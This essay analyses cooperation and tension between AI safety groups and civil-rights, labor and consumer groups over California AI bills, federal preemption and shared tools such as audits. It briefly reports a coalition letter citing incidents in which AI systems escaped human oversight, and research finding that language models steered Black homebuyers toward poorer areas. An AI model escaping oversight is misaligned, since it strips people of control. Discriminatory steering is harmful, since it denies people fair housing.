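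AB 1018 was much harder to support. It had more than 80 registered opponents, including hospitals, banks, insurers and local governments. The University of California supported SB 53 but opposed AB 1018, which its health system expected to cost $42 million at first and about $24 million a year afterward. Late amendments exempted generative AI systems, which moved the bill further from what AI safety researchers study. An AI safety group with a few staff had plausible reasons to stay out of it. But it could have signed a joint letter with almost no effort, as the unions and privacy groups did for SB 53, though the sponsors may never have asked it to.

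Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan paused the bill in September 2025. In her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), Samantha Gordon of TechEquity said that "massive industry opposition" showed how much the state needed the bill. It returned in August 2026 in a far narrower form, according to the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). The official summary of the August 28 text no longer mentions impact assessments. Developers would only have had to give their customers instructions, while the customers would still have had to give people notice and an appeal after an unfavorable decision. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, even this version failed to pass the Senate before the session ended.

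Bills about AI at work followed the same pattern. On October 13, 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have limited how employers use automated systems to manage and discipline workers. He objected that it burdened businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools". A narrower successor, SB 947, required a person to investigate before an employer disciplined or fired anyone on a computer's recommendation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed unions of teachers, faculty, school employees and firefighters among the bill's supporters. It also quoted a joint letter from groups including the labor federation, EFF and TechEquity Action, but named no AI safety organization.

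In 2024 Newsom signed many bills on present harms but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. In 2025 he signed the bill on catastrophic risk but vetoed a major one on automated decisions. In both years he vetoed the bill that would have imposed more on business, and that pattern fits his record better than a preference for addressing one kind of harm.

### The fight over federal preemption

The two sides found it easiest to cooperate when Congress and the president threatened to block both kinds of state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The progressive group Demand Progress organized a letter against the moratorium, signed by more than 100 organizations, including the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Alphabet Workers Union. Encode and the Future of Life Institute also campaigned against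 it. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it from the bill. PYMNTS reported that the moratorium's failure added momentum to state efforts to regulate AI.

In December 2025, President Trump tried to block state AI laws by executive order instead, telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The order criticized Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by name, but its reasoning about burdens on AI companies applied equally to SB 53. EPIC has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

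In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a compromise draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law.

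A bargain like this could have divided the two camps. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specified that the suspension covered laws on the *development* of AI, which fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act well. A law on how employers use hiring software might have survived, though perhaps not a requirement that the software's developer test it for bias. An AI safety group might reasonably have given up SB 53, which requires no audits, for a federal law that required them. A civil-rights group would have gained nothing from audits for catastrophic risk and might have lost bias-testing requirements.

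Both camps objected to a bipartisan draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years. Unions and consumer advocates opposed the loss of state protections, Tech Times reported. An AI safety group said the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress offered stricter audits, that would weaken the safety group's objection but not that of the unions and consumer advocates.

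Two letters to Senate leaders in September 2026 show that the cooperation had grown. On September 16, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Encode wrote one jointly with groups that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They cited incidents that summer in which AI systems had escaped human oversight, and asked for binding safety standards written by the government, independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

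This was a considerable change for Consumer Reports, which had backed Colorado's law and AB 1018 but had not registered support for SB 1047 or SB 53. It now endorsed the AI safety movement's central concern, in stronger terms than SAG-AFTRA or the National Organization for Women had used in 2024. But the letter included no requests on discrimination, and the ACLU, the NAACP and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a large coalition of civil-rights groups, did not sign it.

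Two days earlier, the Leadership Conference had sent a separate letter with eight other organizations, including the Legal Defense Fund, UnidosUS and the National Fair Housing Alliance. A bill on digital assets included a clause that would let financial firms test AI products while exempt from some existing laws, and the groups feared this would weaken protections against discrimination in lending and housing. They cited research by the National Fair Housing Alliance, which found that leading language models steered Black homebuyers toward areas with fewer economic opportunities. No AI safety organization signed this letter. Common Cause, which campaigns for democratic reform, signed both letters.

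Other groups wanted Congress to act but did not necessarily agree on what it should do. In August, *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (Brown, 2026) reported that civil-rights advocates feared federal policy would hinder states from regulating discriminatory AI. Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties called for a comprehensive federal framework for AI development on September 24 (Minnesota Attorney General, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

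As of late November, Congress was considering a federal floor, meaning minimum rules that states could exceed. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that technology companies had lost fights over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut.

Groups need to agree on very little to oppose a moratorium on state legislation, because each wants to protect its own bills. One may see no value in SB 53, and another may never have heard of AB 1018. The September 16 letter is better evidence of an alliance because its signatories also agreed on what the federal rules should contain. Rights groups and AI safety groups have produced no comparable joint proposal on discrimination.

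### Whether the alliance could last

The best practical argument for an alliance is that both groups need similar tools. In July 2025, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that critics of SB 53, AB 1018 and two other AI bills had all doubted that there were enough qualified auditors. The staff replied that an audit requirement would create a market for auditors, and compared letting companies audit themselves to letting students grade their own exams. Wiener agreed to require annual audits in SB 53 starting in 2030, then dropped them in September. If more organizations had pressed for auditing across all four bills, they might have had a better chance of keeping the requirement.

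The tools are only partly alike. An auditor who checks whether a model can help make a pathogen needs biology experts and access to the model before release, while an auditor of hiring software needs data about applicants and statistics on who was hired. Both auditors need independence from the company and a legal right to see its records, so lawmakers could write common rules on those points.

Rights groups and AI safety groups could work together more easily on whistleblower laws, since a single statute could protect employees who report any serious harm. SB 53, however, covers only employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents, and it protects only reports of catastrophic risk or violations of the act. Rights groups would have to persuade AI safety groups to seek broader protections.

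Liability may be the hardest tool for the two camps to share. AB 1018 would have let public agencies seek up to $25,000 for each violation, which could add up for a system that made thousands of decisions. Inspection beforehand matters more for a catastrophe that could bankrupt the company responsible. Still, both camps want companies to pay for the harm their products cause, and both have faced many of the same lobbyists.

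Some fairness scholars reject the alliance for reasons that shared tools would not resolve. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the race to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do almost any intellectual task, grew out of ideologies with roots in eugenics. They counted effective altruism, which funded much of AI safety, among these ideologies. In their view, even a company that promises a *safe* general intelligence is pursuing the wrong goal, because nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything. They wanted developers to build systems for defined tasks instead. In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and Alex Hanna accused both people who predict an AI utopia and those who predict doom of hype.

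We can't tell from a movement's intellectual history whether a particular audit law would work. The ironworkers and parents' groups that supported SB 53 did not need to accept effective altruism to do so. But Gebru and Torres's point about testing deserves a serious answer from AI safety groups, who often say that current tests are inadequate. The point would support rules much stricter than SB 53, and it should appeal to anyone who fears losing control of a general-purpose system.

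A more immediate reason for rights advocates to be cautious is that support has gone mostly one way. Unions, privacy groups and consumer organizations supported SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, but AI safety organizations did not register support for AB 1018, even though its sponsors included two supporters of SB 53. The imbalance does not prove bad faith, and the new supporters of SB 53 had their own reasons for wanting it. But a coalition will have trouble keeping members whom it regularly asks for help and seldom helps in return.

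By October 2026, some of the cooperation had moved into electoral politics. Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that the AI safety group Guardrails Action had warned politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they would not commit to safety regulation.
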